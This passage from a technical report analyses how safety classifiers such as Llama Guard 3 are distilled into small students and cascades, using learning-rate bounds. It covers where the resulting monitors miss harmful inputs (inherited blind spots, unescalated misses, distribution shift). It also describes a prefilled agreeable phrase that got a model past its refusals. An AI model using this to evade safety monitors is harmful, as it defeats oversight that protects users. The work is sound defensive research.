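| 40% | 25.6% | 26.1% | 27.7% | 14.4% | 14.2% | 14.9% |
| 100% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the fast curve fits better from 10% upwards. On CIFAR-10, both curves are off by about half a percentage point or less, which is too close to the variation between runs to tell which fits better. Neither curve fits at 2%. The CIFAR-100 results therefore hint at a fast approach to a floor, but they are for accuracy, and disagreement with the teacher may fall at a different rate.

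The largest study is about language models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, used students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of text. They measured cross-entropy on real text, which is low if a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Their formula for the student's cross-entropy is

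L_S = L_T + F·(A/N^p + B/D^q)^r,

where L_T is the teacher's cross-entropy, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the transfer set. The other letters, apart from F, are fitted constants. F depends on the strength of the teacher:

F = L_T^(−c₀)·(1 + (L_T/(c₂·L̃))^(1/c₃))^(−c₁c₃).

L̃ is the cross-entropy the same student would reach if it were trained on D tokens of real text without a teacher. The formula predicts cross-entropy to within about 1%. Because all its constants are positive, it can't describe a student that beats its teacher, although some students in the runs did.

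The fitted values are q = 0.637 and r = 0.764. If the student is so large that A/N^p hardly matters, and F stays constant, the student's excess over the teacher falls like D^(−0.49), which is nearly 1/√D. Ten times as many tokens would then reduce the excess by a factor of about three. With a smaller student, A/N^p sets a floor that the excess can't fall below, however many tokens are used.

The data cover a wide enough range of D to distinguish an exponent of ½ from an exponent of 1 for cross-entropy. They don't show a slow rate for decisions, because two models can have the same cross-entropy and choose different tokens. F also changes with D, because L̃ does. In addition, neighboring tokens in a text aren't independent examples.

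Busbridge and colleagues also found a *capacity gap*, where improving the teacher beyond some point produces a worse student. In every case, students matched stronger teachers less closely, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. They attribute this to a gap in learning capacity, which includes both what the student can express and how well training works. Their results therefore don't separate the approximation gap τ from the training failure μ.

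*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies classifiers that identify which particle produced a jet, a spray of particles from a collision. Distillation reduced the divergence from the teacher in all 30 pairs of models, by more than half on average. Even with only 2,000 parameters, one type of student became slightly more like its teacher, while another gained nothing from distillation. The comparison varies the student's size, so it can't show a rate in n either.

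### When disagreement helps

When the student and teacher were both ResNet-56 networks, a larger transfer set increased their agreement but reduced the student's accuracy. With a three-network teacher, which was much more accurate than a single network, a larger transfer set increased both agreement and student accuracy.

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that some disagreement between student and teacher is useful. In one experiment, some of the training labels were wrong. The teacher had low confidence in those labels, and the student had even less. The student was 3% more accurate than the teacher, which had the same architecture. Distillation hurt when the teacher hadn't fully learned its training data.

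Newer work on language models also separates agreement from performance. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation increases agreement, but that agreement correlates only weakly with the student's performance. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which fits power laws to students' task scores, the student's best score exceeded the teacher's whenever the teacher was the smaller model. Lanzillotta and colleagues, however, found that agreement correlates strongly with the gain from distillation. These findings are compatible if agreement helps mainly when the teacher performs much better than the student could without distillation.

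Imperfect agreement, then, may not matter to someone who only wants an accurate classifier, but it does matter for a filter that has to reproduce a vetted teacher. If reviewers have measured the teacher's misses, examined its mistakes and approved its threshold, their findings apply to the student only where it makes the same decisions. Suppose the two disagree on 2% of a million prompts and the student is right in 60% of those cases. The student makes 4,000 fewer mistakes overall, but it also makes 8,000 that the teacher didn't make and that no reviewer has seen.

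*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student retaining its teacher's score shouldn't be the default evidence that distillation worked. The operator could vet the student separately and keep the improvement, but that requires reliable labels for harmful prompts, which are rare. Checking the student's agreement with the teacher only requires running the teacher.

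A student that trains for a limited time learns little along the directions in which inputs vary least. This improved the student in the experiment with wrong labels by removing noise, but it is a risk for a filter, because a rare kind of harmful prompt may lie in those directions. The student could then miss such prompts while its overall accuracy improves.

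## Distilling a guard model into a small text classifier

Two published projects, *HarmAug* and an August 2026 recipe by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, have compressed Llama Guard 3 8B into a small stand-alone classifier. The students in the August 2026 recipe run on an ordinary processor. Both projects measure accuracy, but neither gives a detailed learning curve. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) varies the amount of data for LeanGuard, a guard of similar size, but LeanGuard has no teacher and learns from an existing labeled corpus.

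| | da Cruz Filho and colleagues | *HarmAug* | Na |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the student sees of the teacher | Decisions, by category | Decisions | No teacher |
| True labels in training | Only to correct some known errors | For the original examples, not the generated ones | For all examples |
| What the tests compare the student with | True labels | True labels | True labels |
| Amounts of data | 75,022 and 97,354 prompts | 20,000 to 100,000 generated prompts | A quarter and all of 127,465 examples |

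### A recipe for ordinary processors

Llama Guard 3 labels the type of harm it finds in a prompt. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues mapped these types to seven categories, such as self-harm, hate and defamation, and harmful advice. Each student has one output per category and blocks a prompt if any output exceeds 0.5. The main version of the recipe uses 75,022 prompts whose licenses allow commercial use, and a research version adds about 22,000 others.

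The teacher passed 68% of the whole corpus and found only about 1,300 cases of self-harm. To keep the students from ignoring such rare categories, the loss gives extra weight to flagged examples. For the neural students, the weight is the square root of the ratio of unflagged to flagged examples, capped at 12, which gives about 8.6 for self-harm. Without the weights, one of the smallest students blocked 26% of harmful prompts instead of 49%.

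Weighting also changes the student's cut-off for flagging a prompt. With a weight of 8.6 on flagged prompts, the student should flag a prompt when the probability that the teacher would flag it exceeds about 10%, because 1/(1 + 8.6) is 10.4%. Minimizing disagreement with the teacher would require a cut-off of 50%. The weights make no difference to a student that can match the teacher exactly, but they lead any other student to produce more false alarms and fewer misses.

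The table shows results on 1,176 prompts from the public AI safety benchmark AILuminate, 3,000 adversarial prompts, and 600 harmless ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that belong in the category) and recall (the share of the category's prompts that the model flags). The figures are averages over the seven categories.

| Model | Parameters | F1, AILuminate | F1, adversarial | False alarms | Median latency |
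|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% | Not measured |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% | 8 ms |
| BiLSTM | 4 million | 0.439 | 0.477 | 20.3% | 1.3 ms |
| TextCNN | 4 million | 0.451 | 0.502 | 20.8% | 0.4 ms |
| Logistic regression | 200,000 text features | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% | 1.1 ms |

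The F1 scores are uncertain by two or three points in either direction, so DistilBERT's lead over its teacher on adversarial prompts may be due to chance. The latency given for Qwen2.5 is that of a compressed version, whose F1 on AILuminate is only 0.467. Logistic regression, which uses only short sequences of words and characters, did best of the students on AILuminate, but it blocked a quarter of the harmless prompts.

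The researchers note that all the prompts are in English, that their hardware limited them to teachers of at most 8 billion parameters, and that they didn't check how well the benchmarks' categories match their seven. Even the strongest models missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts.

### Generated examples for the transfer set

A public collection of harmful prompts contains only the kinds its creators thought of. *HarmAug* therefore adds to WildGuardMix, a labeled collection of prompts and answers, by having a language model with 2 billion parameters write 100,000 more harmful prompts. Such models normally refuse, but this one complied 97% of the time instead of 13% when the researchers began its answer with an agreeable phrase. Two other models then wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each prompt. Llama Guard 3 labeled each prompt three times, paired with the refusal, the harmful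 answer and an empty answer.

The student is a DeBERTa encoder with 435 million parameters. Half of its loss measures the mismatch with the teacher and half the mismatch with the true label. The researchers also tried several degrees of smoothing on the teacher's scores, but hard labels gave the best accuracy.

With hard labels, if the teacher flags a prompt that is labeled harmless, the loss, which weights the two labels equally, is lowest at a score of exactly 50%. The student's decision then depends on what it has learned from similar prompts. If the student were instead trained on a teacher score of 90%, its target would be 45%, which favors the true label. Generated pairs have no such conflict because the teacher's decision also serves as the true label.

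The researchers measured AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, which summarizes performance over all thresholds:

| Test data | Teacher | Student without generated data | Student with generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.887 | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.482 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.813 | 0.834 | 0.827 |
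| Average | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.836 |

The average F1 rose much less, from 0.727 to 0.736, while the teacher scored 0.708. Nearly all of the gain in AUPRC comes from OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, which contain prompts without answers. The generated examples didn't help on WildGuardMix, where the test data resemble the original training data. They probably help by covering new kinds of input, which a count of examples can't measure.

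Larger students also scored higher. With generated data, the average AUPRC rose from 0.759 for a DeBERTa with 71 million parameters to 0.809 for one with 184 million and 0.836 for the largest. Running the largest on the WildGuardMix test set cost 2.2 cents on a rented GPU, compared with 8.3 cents for Llama Guard 3, and used about an eighth as much memory.

### What more examples add

The average AUPRC in *HarmAug* kept rising between 20,000 and 100,000 generated prompts, but the gains shrank. The researchers suspect this is because the prompts repeat, since the model writes each one without access to the earlier ones. If so, 100,000 generated prompts are equivalent to fewer than 100,000 independent ones, and the curve would flatten even if the student could still learn more from new, different prompts.

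Da Cruz Filho and colleagues compared the two training sets on TextCNN. With 30% more prompts, F1 rose by 0.005 on AILuminate but fell by 0.006 on adversarial prompts, and false alarms rose from 16.7% to 19.3%. They trained only once on each set, and the additional prompts came from different sources, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly error falls as training data grows.

The cleanest comparison comes from LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters. Na reports an average F1 of 81.4 with a quarter of the corpus and 82.9 with all of it. Suppose the shortfall from 100 is a constant plus a term that shrinks with the number of training examples, n. With unlimited data, F1 would reach 83.4 if that term falls like 1/n, or 84.4 if it falls like 1/√n. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the scores vary by about 0.3 from run to run. Under either assumption,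 more examples of the same kind would add at most about 1.5 points.

### Agreement with the teacher

As with the half-billion-parameter student, the recipe's published totals barely limit how often DistilBERT might disagree with its teacher. The rate could be anywhere from 3.7% to 46%.

Small encoders can reach good accuracy without copying a guard, so accuracy alone doesn't show that distillation was responsible. LeanGuard is one example. Another is *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), in which an encoder with 300 million parameters learned from a labeled corpus and from categories assigned by GPT-4.1. Its average F1 on prompts was 87.7, compared with 82.5 for Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters.

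As one indirect check, *HarmAug* trained a language model to write prompts that draw harmful answers from a chatbot, rewarding it according to the student's scores. The average reward reached 0.83, and when Llama Guard 3 scored 1,024 of the resulting prompts, its average was 0.82. With two older classifiers in the student's place, the reward reached 0.84 but Llama Guard 3's average was zero. So the *HarmAug* student's high scores mostly matched its teacher's, even on prompts optimized to raise them. But this test can't reveal harmful prompts that the student misses, because the generator isn't rewarded for writing them.

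It is easy to measure directly how often a student agrees with its teacher. *How2Everything* (2026), which isn't about safety, used 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts to distill it into an 8-billion-parameter judge that checks instructions for critical mistakes. The student agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of a test set and with the majority of human annotators on 80.5%.

### A capacity bound for these students

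Without measuring the disagreement, one could try to bound it from the number of examples. The class of the recipe's DistilBERT student contains every classifier that its 66 million weights can produce. The exact VC dimension of this class is unknown, so the number of weights has to stand in for the capacity d. Nobody has measured the approximation gap τ.

If we make the generous assumptions that τ is zero and that the student matches every label in the transfer set, the survival argument bounds its disagreement by ln(|H|/δ)/n. For 16-bit weights, this is roughly 11.1 times the number of weights divided by the number of examples. The table uses this bound with δ = 1% and treats each student as having a single output that flags or passes a prompt. The linear student in the first row is hypothetical. It takes as input the 768 numbers that a pretrained DistilBERT uses to represent a text, and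 DistilBERT is *frozen*, meaning that training doesn't change it.

| Student | Weights | Examples | Rate d/n | Bound on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on frozen features | 769 | 75,022 | 1% | 11% |
| Linear, on text features | 200,001 | 75,022 | 267% | 3,000% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 75,022 | 88,000% | 980,000% |
| DeBERTa in *HarmAug* | 435 million | 300,000 generated pairs | 145,000% | 1,600,000% |

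Disagreement can never exceed 100%, so a bound above that is *vacuous*, meaning it rules nothing out. To bring DistilBERT's bound down to 11%, the teacher would have to label 6.4 billion prompts, which would take 60 years at the recipe's speed. DistilBERT may still copy the teacher well, because the bound covers every possible setting of the weights, including settings that memorize the transfer set and fail everywhere else. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already represents language well and usually stays close to it, but a bound based on the number of weights doesn't reflect this.

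The 11% bound for the linear student is informative, because a student that passes every prompt would disagree with the teacher on about a third of them. The bound holds for new prompts from the same mix of sources, which may differ from a service's real traffic. It also applies to a single output, and rises to 80% for a student with seven outputs.

The weak point is the assumption that τ is zero. *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (2024) describes a linear guard on frozen features with at most a few thousand weights, trained on a small number of examples. The best evidence for a copy of Llama Guard 3 comes from Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They used 600 examples to train linear classifiers to predict Llama Guard 3's decisions about a chatbot's answers from the chatbot's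 internal activations. The AUC against Llama Guard 3's decisions was 96.5% on one dataset and 88.6% on another.

If the classifier's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for flagged and passed answers, and both are equally common, these figures correspond to disagreements of about 10% and 20%. The small sample may account for part of this disagreement. If we take 10% as a rough value for τ and set the constants to one, the earlier formula τ + √(τd/n) + d/n gives 14% for the hypothetical student. Most of that 14% comes from the gap τ, so better features would help more than additional labels.

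Even linear classifiers can do better than the theory guarantees. Bakker and Louizos used activations with 2,048 to 4,096 numbers, so d/n is between 340% and 680%, yet the classifiers clearly learned something.

An operator who has already trained a student can measure its disagreement with the teacher directly, without these bounds. On 10,000 prompts not used in training, the measured disagreement is within 1.6 percentage points of the true one with 99% confidence, by the formula for observed frequencies, 2e^(−2ε²n). The margin is the same whether the student has 769 weights or 435 million, because there is only one candidate to check. Llama Guard 3 would need about 49 minutes to label the prompts at the recipe's speed.

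### Errors that come from the teacher

Small classifiers tolerate random mistakes in their labels fairly well. When Na corrupted 30% of LeanGuard's training labels at random, F1 fell from 83.0 to 80.6, slightly below the score with clean labels and a quarter of the data. Random errors on similar prompts largely cancel out. But a teacher tends to make the same mistake on similar prompts, so the student learns to repeat it.

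Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found two such blind spots in Llama Guard 3. It often failed to recognize personal information, so they added that category to 1,711 synthetic prompts written to contain it. It also labeled as safe about 240 prompts from two collections that contain only harmful prompts. The researchers took categories for about 150 of these from a smaller guard model and the original datasets' labels, and dropped the other 90. They could make these corrections only because they knew how the prompts had been produced, so the labels still contain mistakes on ordinary prompts.

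The student also learns how the teacher assigns categories. Llama Guard 3 nearly always assigns a single category of harm, and only 13 of its 25,997 unsafe labels in the commercial data have two. The Qwen2.5 student never assigned two categories on the benchmark.

Harmful advice was the weakest category, with an F1 of about 0.20 on the full benchmark for both the teacher and a student with 4 million parameters. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the category is badly defined, since models of such different sizes fail in the same way. That may be true, but the students learned from the teacher's labels, so we would expect them to share its failures. The researchers had also broadened the category beyond the type of harm that Llama Guard 3 reports. The teacher has no code for the added part, so the students couldn't learn to recognize it from the teacher's labels.

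A teacher that applies its policy well may still be using a different policy from the operator or the test set. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a language model labeled examples according to a deployer's written policy, which counts some commitments to assist as unsafe. Its labels matched the human labels on 91.9% of one dataset and 93.0% of another. A perfect copy of this model would therefore be scored as wrong on about 8% of the first dataset and 7% of the second, in some cases because the policies differ and in others because the model made a real mistake.

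A student can fail on the same inputs as its teacher and still be easier to fix. Both the *HarmAug* student and its teacher, Llama Guard 3, initially failed to detect harmful conversations written in ASCII codes, with an AUPRC below 0.5. The researchers fine-tuned both models on 25 such examples mixed with ordinary ones. The student's AUPRC on encoded conversations rose above 0.9, while Llama Guard 3 still performed poorly. After this fine-tuning, the operator needs true labels to check the student on encoded conversations, because agreement with the original teacher is the wrong goal there.

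## A cheap filter in front of a large safety classifier

When a student is used alone, like the ones distilled from Llama Guard, each of its false alarms blocks a harmless prompt. In a *cascade*, the student only selects which inputs go to the teacher, so it can flag far more inputs than the teacher does without blocking any harmless ones itself.

### Probes on the model's own activations

A linear probe classifies inputs by a weighted sum of a language model's activations. It adds almost no computation because the model already computes those activations. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested such probes at Anthropic, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were attempts to get information about biological weapons, and the other half were harmless.

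They tried three kinds of probe. The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt. The EMA probe has the same weights but scores each token separately, keeps an exponential moving average of the scores, and takes its highest value. The suffix probe adds a question about whether the prompt is harmful and uses the activations at the last token. They also retrained only the last layer of the protected model as a classifier. For comparison, they trained separate, smaller language models on the same task:

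| Classifier | Cost, relative to the protected model | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than a separate model that costs 0.6% |
| EMA probe | 0.1% | Between separate models that cost 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between separate models that cost 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Close to a separate model that costs 25% |

Detection is measured over false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. Because the model's architecture is confidential, the compute figures in the middle column are illustrative, except for the suffix probe's.

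Putting an EMA probe or a retrained layer in front of a full-size classifier cut the total compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages make different errors, so the first stage removes more of the large classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections. They hadn't tested the probes against people trying to defeat them.

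### The production system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores each exchange (the user's message and the model's response) while the model is still writing. If the score exceeds a threshold, a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The final logit is 55% of the probe's logit plus 45% of the larger classifier's.

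Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an exchange before it is complete. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless text, and only one of them may turn harmful later. With ordinary cross-entropy, which counts every position equally, the best score for the shared text would be 50%. The researchers therefore average the probe's logits over 16 consecutive tokens, which gives a smoothed logit z_t at each position t, and multiply the cross-entropy at that position by

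w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s),

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. A position with a logit of 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with a logit of −4. The probe can therefore give a harmless beginning a low score at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the weights concentrate the loss on the most confident false alarm. That suits a monitor that runs during the response, where one high score is enough to trigger a flag.

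The researchers compared this system with three earlier ones:

| System | Relative compute | Share of production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
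| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for its original system. It also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05%. The researchers' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the reduction from that rate is about a third. Both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one, although the rates come from different periods.

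In about 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, participants found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak (an attack that works for most harmful questions). The cascade of two language models had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate we would expect 1.7 in 198,000, so the difference between the two cascades could easily be due to chance.

### Did the probes have a teacher?

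The 2025 probes were trained on labels set when the data was generated, not on labels from a teacher. A language model wrote each prompt to be either harmful or harmless.

In 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used distillation to train a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, replacing the data labels with scores from a large classifier fine-tuned from the same model. They report that the original labels worked about as well, and they don't specify which kind they used for the production probe. The Claude Sonnet 4 probe used about a quarter of the available exchanges, and adding more didn't improve it. It was probably close to the best that a linear probe can do on that data, but this doesn't show how fast it approached that limit.

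In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained Google DeepMind's Gemini probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The labels came from security experts and synthetic conversations, so these probes had no teacher either.

All three projects measure detection against true labels. To design a cascade, we also need to know how often the first stage passes something the second stage would have flagged. The learning rates apply to this question if we treat the second stage as the teacher, even when the first stage was trained on other labels.

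### From disagreement to misses

Let the flag rate π be the share of traffic that the teacher flags, and let the disagreement ε be the share on which the student and teacher differ. In the worst case, every disagreement is an input that the teacher flags and the student passes, so the student misses a fraction ε/π of the flagged inputs.

If the teacher flags 0.01% of traffic and the student may miss at most 1% of that, the disagreement can't exceed one in a million. The table shows how many random examples a student with d = 1,000 needs for a miss rate of 1%, leaving out constants:

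| Flag rate π | Required disagreement ε | Fast rate, d/ε | Slow rate, d/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 10⁷ | 10¹¹ |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 10⁸ | 10¹³ |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ |

At the Llama Guard recipe's speed of 3.4 prompts per second, labeling the number of prompts in the last row would take about nine years at the fast rate and nine million years at the slow one. Real probes can also have far more than 1,000 weights. In an example that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use to estimate costs, the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so a probe on all the layers has about 188,000 weights.

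### Sampling flagged inputs separately

A billion random examples contain about 100,000 flagged ones. The student needs far fewer than the other 999,900,000 to learn what harmless traffic looks like.

Suppose the trainer collects 100,000 flagged and 100,000 unflagged examples, and the student matches the teacher on all of them. On an equal mix of the two, the fast rate d/n gives a disagreement rate of 0.5%. This is the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, so neither can exceed 1%. A miss rate of m therefore requires about d/m flagged examples, regardless of the flag rate. At the slow rate, it requires d/m², which is 10 million for a 1% miss rate.

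The flag rate still determines how hard it is to find these examples in real traffic:

| Source of 100,000 flagged examples | Teacher runs | Time at 3.4 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Random traffic, 0.01% flagged | 1 billion | 9 years |
| The 5.5% of traffic that an existing filter selects | 55 million | 6 months |
| Generated prompts, if the teacher flags half | 200,000 | 16 hours |

The second row assumes that the existing filter selects nearly all the flagged inputs. If it misses some kind of flagged input, that kind never reaches the new student's training set, so the student may miss it too. Generating prompts, as in *HarmAug*, takes far fewer resources, but the 1% guarantee then applies to the generator's mixture of prompts, which may differ from the flagged prompts in real traffic.

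The trainer can't replace these sources with a clever search that uses only the teacher's decisions, because a small flagged region can be as hard to find as the hidden interval. Exact scores from a linear teacher would make flagged examples unnecessary, but a fine-tuned language model is unlikely to be linear in the probe's features.

### A limit on false alarms

An operator can send only a limited amount of traffic to the teacher. *Neyman-Pearson classification* minimizes one kind of error while keeping the other below a fixed limit. Here, the learner picks the student with the lowest miss rate among those whose false alarm rate stays within the limit.

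*Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2024) determines how fast the miss rate approaches the lowest one that any classifier in the class can achieve within the limit on false alarms. In the theorem, n is the number of flagged inputs in the training data and excludes harmless ones. Kalan and Kpotufe first assume that the learner knows the distribution of harmless inputs, then show that similar rates hold if it has a large enough sample of them.

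The rate depends on whether the class *separates three points*, meaning that for some inputs A, B and C, two of its classifiers both pass A, only the first flags B, and only the second flags C. If the class does this, the worst-case rate is √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. Upper bounds of this form were already known, but Kalan and Kpotufe gave what they believe is the first matching lower bound. Every class with a VC dimension of at least 3 separates three points, so this slow rate applies to linear filters with an offset and two or more features.

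If a class doesn't separate three points, as with cut-offs on a single score, the rate is d/n or even zero. A lower cut-off flags everything that a higher one does, so the learner should choose the lowest cut-off within the limit. If the distribution of harmless examples' scores is known, and there is a lowest such cut-off, the learner needs no flagged examples.

The rate is slow for the same reason as in the earlier two-region example, where choosing the better student took about 54,000 examples. If the two regions divide only the flagged inputs, all 54,000 have to be flagged. At a flag rate of 0.01%, collecting that many takes about 540 million random prompts.

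A margin condition can make learning faster here too, but it isn't enough on its own. In theory, the best rule divides how common an input is among flagged inputs by how common it is among harmless ones, and flags the input if this ratio exceeds a cut-off. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) bounds the excess miss rate by assuming that few harmless inputs have a ratio near the cut-off (the margin condition), but that not too few do (the *detection condition*). *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes the detection condition as a force opposite to the margin assumption.

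The detection condition matters because the cut-off depends on the false alarm limit, so the learner has to estimate the cut-off from data. If almost no harmless inputs have ratios near the cut-off, a small error in the estimated false alarm rate can shift it a long way.

### Containing the flagged region

Kalan and Kpotufe's slow rate can occur only if every student within the false alarm limit misses something the teacher flags. If a student within the limit flags everything the teacher does, its flagged region contains the teacher's, although the two boundaries may be very different.

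In that case the trainer can discard any student that misses even one flagged example, so the survival argument applies and about d/m flagged examples are enough. This guarantee holds even if the student disagrees with the teacher on harmless inputs.

The trainer also has to check that the student doesn't escalate too much. The escalation rate depends only on the student, so the trainer can measure it on unlabeled traffic without running the teacher.

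A very simple class can contain a region that it can't match. Suppose each input has a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the teacher flags 100 tiny intervals scattered between 0.95 and 0.99, which together make up 0.01% of traffic. The student can only apply a single cut-off:

| Student | Disagreement | Miss rate | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0.01% | 100% | 0% |
| Flags scores above 0.95 | 4.99% | 0% | 5% |

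A trainer who minimizes disagreement with the teacher on random traffic ends up with a useless filter, because the cut-off that passes everything has the lowest disagreement. The useful filter disagrees with the teacher 499 times as often.

The production cascade with a probe looks similar. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, while the whole system refused 0.05%, so about 99% of the escalated exchanges ended without a refusal. The probe's flag disagreed with the final decision about 100 times as often as a filter that escalates nothing would.

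The trainer can fit the probe in any way and then set the threshold to the lowest score among n fresh flagged examples. A new flagged input from the same distribution is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it falls below the threshold with probability at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 examples, the expected miss rate is at most 1%. To be 99% sure the miss rate is at most 1%, the trainer needs 459 examples.

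These numbers don't depend on the capacity d, and they hold even for a bad probe. But a bad probe needs a very low threshold to catch every example, so it escalates much more traffic. Most of the training data therefore go toward finding a good probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a related approach for their cascade of two language models, choosing the first threshold so that the first stage flags the vast majority of harmful examples from their internal tests.

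### Guarantees for one kind of error

If the class contains no perfect student, the trainer may still want one that misses almost nothing. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (2014) studies a precise version of this goal, called *reliable learning*. The learner's rate of costly errors must be at most ε, and its rate of other errors must be within ε of the lowest that any classifier in the class achieves without making costly errors. For a first stage, the costly errors are misses. Their rate must be measured as a share of flagged inputs rather than of all traffic, because otherwise a student that passes everything would qualify whenever ε is above π.

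Such a student may be hard to compute even with enough examples. *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) describes the problem as potentially quite challenging and focuses on linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs.

Some classes allow a student that never misses a flagged input. Suppose the teacher passes an input exactly when every feature lies within a certain range, so the inputs it passes form a box. The trainer finds the smallest box that contains all the training examples that the teacher passed, and the student escalates everything outside it. The teacher's box contains the same examples, so the smallest box must lie inside it. The student therefore escalates every input that the teacher would flag, though it may also escalate some that the teacher would pass.

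This method is called the *closure algorithm*. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) defines the closure of a set of examples as the intersection of all the regions in the class that contain those examples. If the class is *intersection-closed*, meaning that the intersection of any of its regions is also in the class, the closure is itself a valid student. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that the algorithm always achieves the optimal fast rate for such classes, up to constants.

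Boxes with 500 features have a VC dimension of 1,000. Up to constant factors, 100,000 harmless examples are enough for a false alarm rate of 1%, and the teacher can label them in about eight hours. The trainer needs no flagged examples, and the miss rate is zero for every π.

The guarantee fails if the teacher flags anything inside the box. It also doesn't extend to ordinary linear filters, because the overlap of two half-spaces is a wedge, which no single linear classifier can represent. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) lists intersections of half-spaces among the intersection-closed classes. With no limit on the number of half-spaces, the closure is the smallest convex region containing the examples. In 1,000 independent Gaussian dimensions, practically every new input lies outside that region even with a million examples, so the student would escalate nearly all of them.

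### What a cascade costs

If the first stage costs c_S per input and the teacher costs c_T, the average cost per input is

c_S + P(escalate)·c_T.

In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' cascade of two language models, the first model costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If we set the second model's cost to 1, the formula gives:

| First stage | c_S | Escalated | Average cost |
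|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Smaller language model | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Linear probe | almost 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

A cascade that starts with the probe uses 7.9 times less compute than one that starts with the smaller language model, which agrees with the roughly eightfold reduction the researchers report. When the smaller language model is the first stage, it accounts for 77% of the total compute because it runs on every input. The probe has 188,000 weights and takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a language model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

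False alarms therefore add little compute. If the operator lowers the probe's threshold until the probe escalates 11% of traffic, average compute rises to 0.11, which is still a quarter of what it is with the smaller language model. Misses are more serious, because inputs that the first stage passes never reach the teacher. The share of harmful inputs that a cascade misses can be as high as the sum of the shares that its two stages miss individually.

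Some cascades also let the first stage flag inputs on its own. In the one Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe's result is final when its score is very low or very high, and a language model handles the scores in between. The language model therefore can't correct a false alarm with a very high score. Kramár and colleagues report a slightly lower error than with Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars are wide.

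### When the inputs change

All these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the transfer set. If the distribution changes but no input becomes more than B times as likely, the disagreement grows at most B-fold, because the limit holds for each input on which the two models differ. If the original disagreement is at most ε = 0.0001% and B = 100, the new disagreement is at most 0.01%.

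The change in the miss rate depends on how the mixture of flagged prompts changes. If every kind of flagged prompt becomes ten times as common, there are ten times as many misses, but the miss rate stays the same. Suppose instead that a student misses every flagged prompt of one kind and no others. If this kind grows from 1% to 50% of flagged prompts, B is 50 and the miss rate also rises from 1% to 50%.

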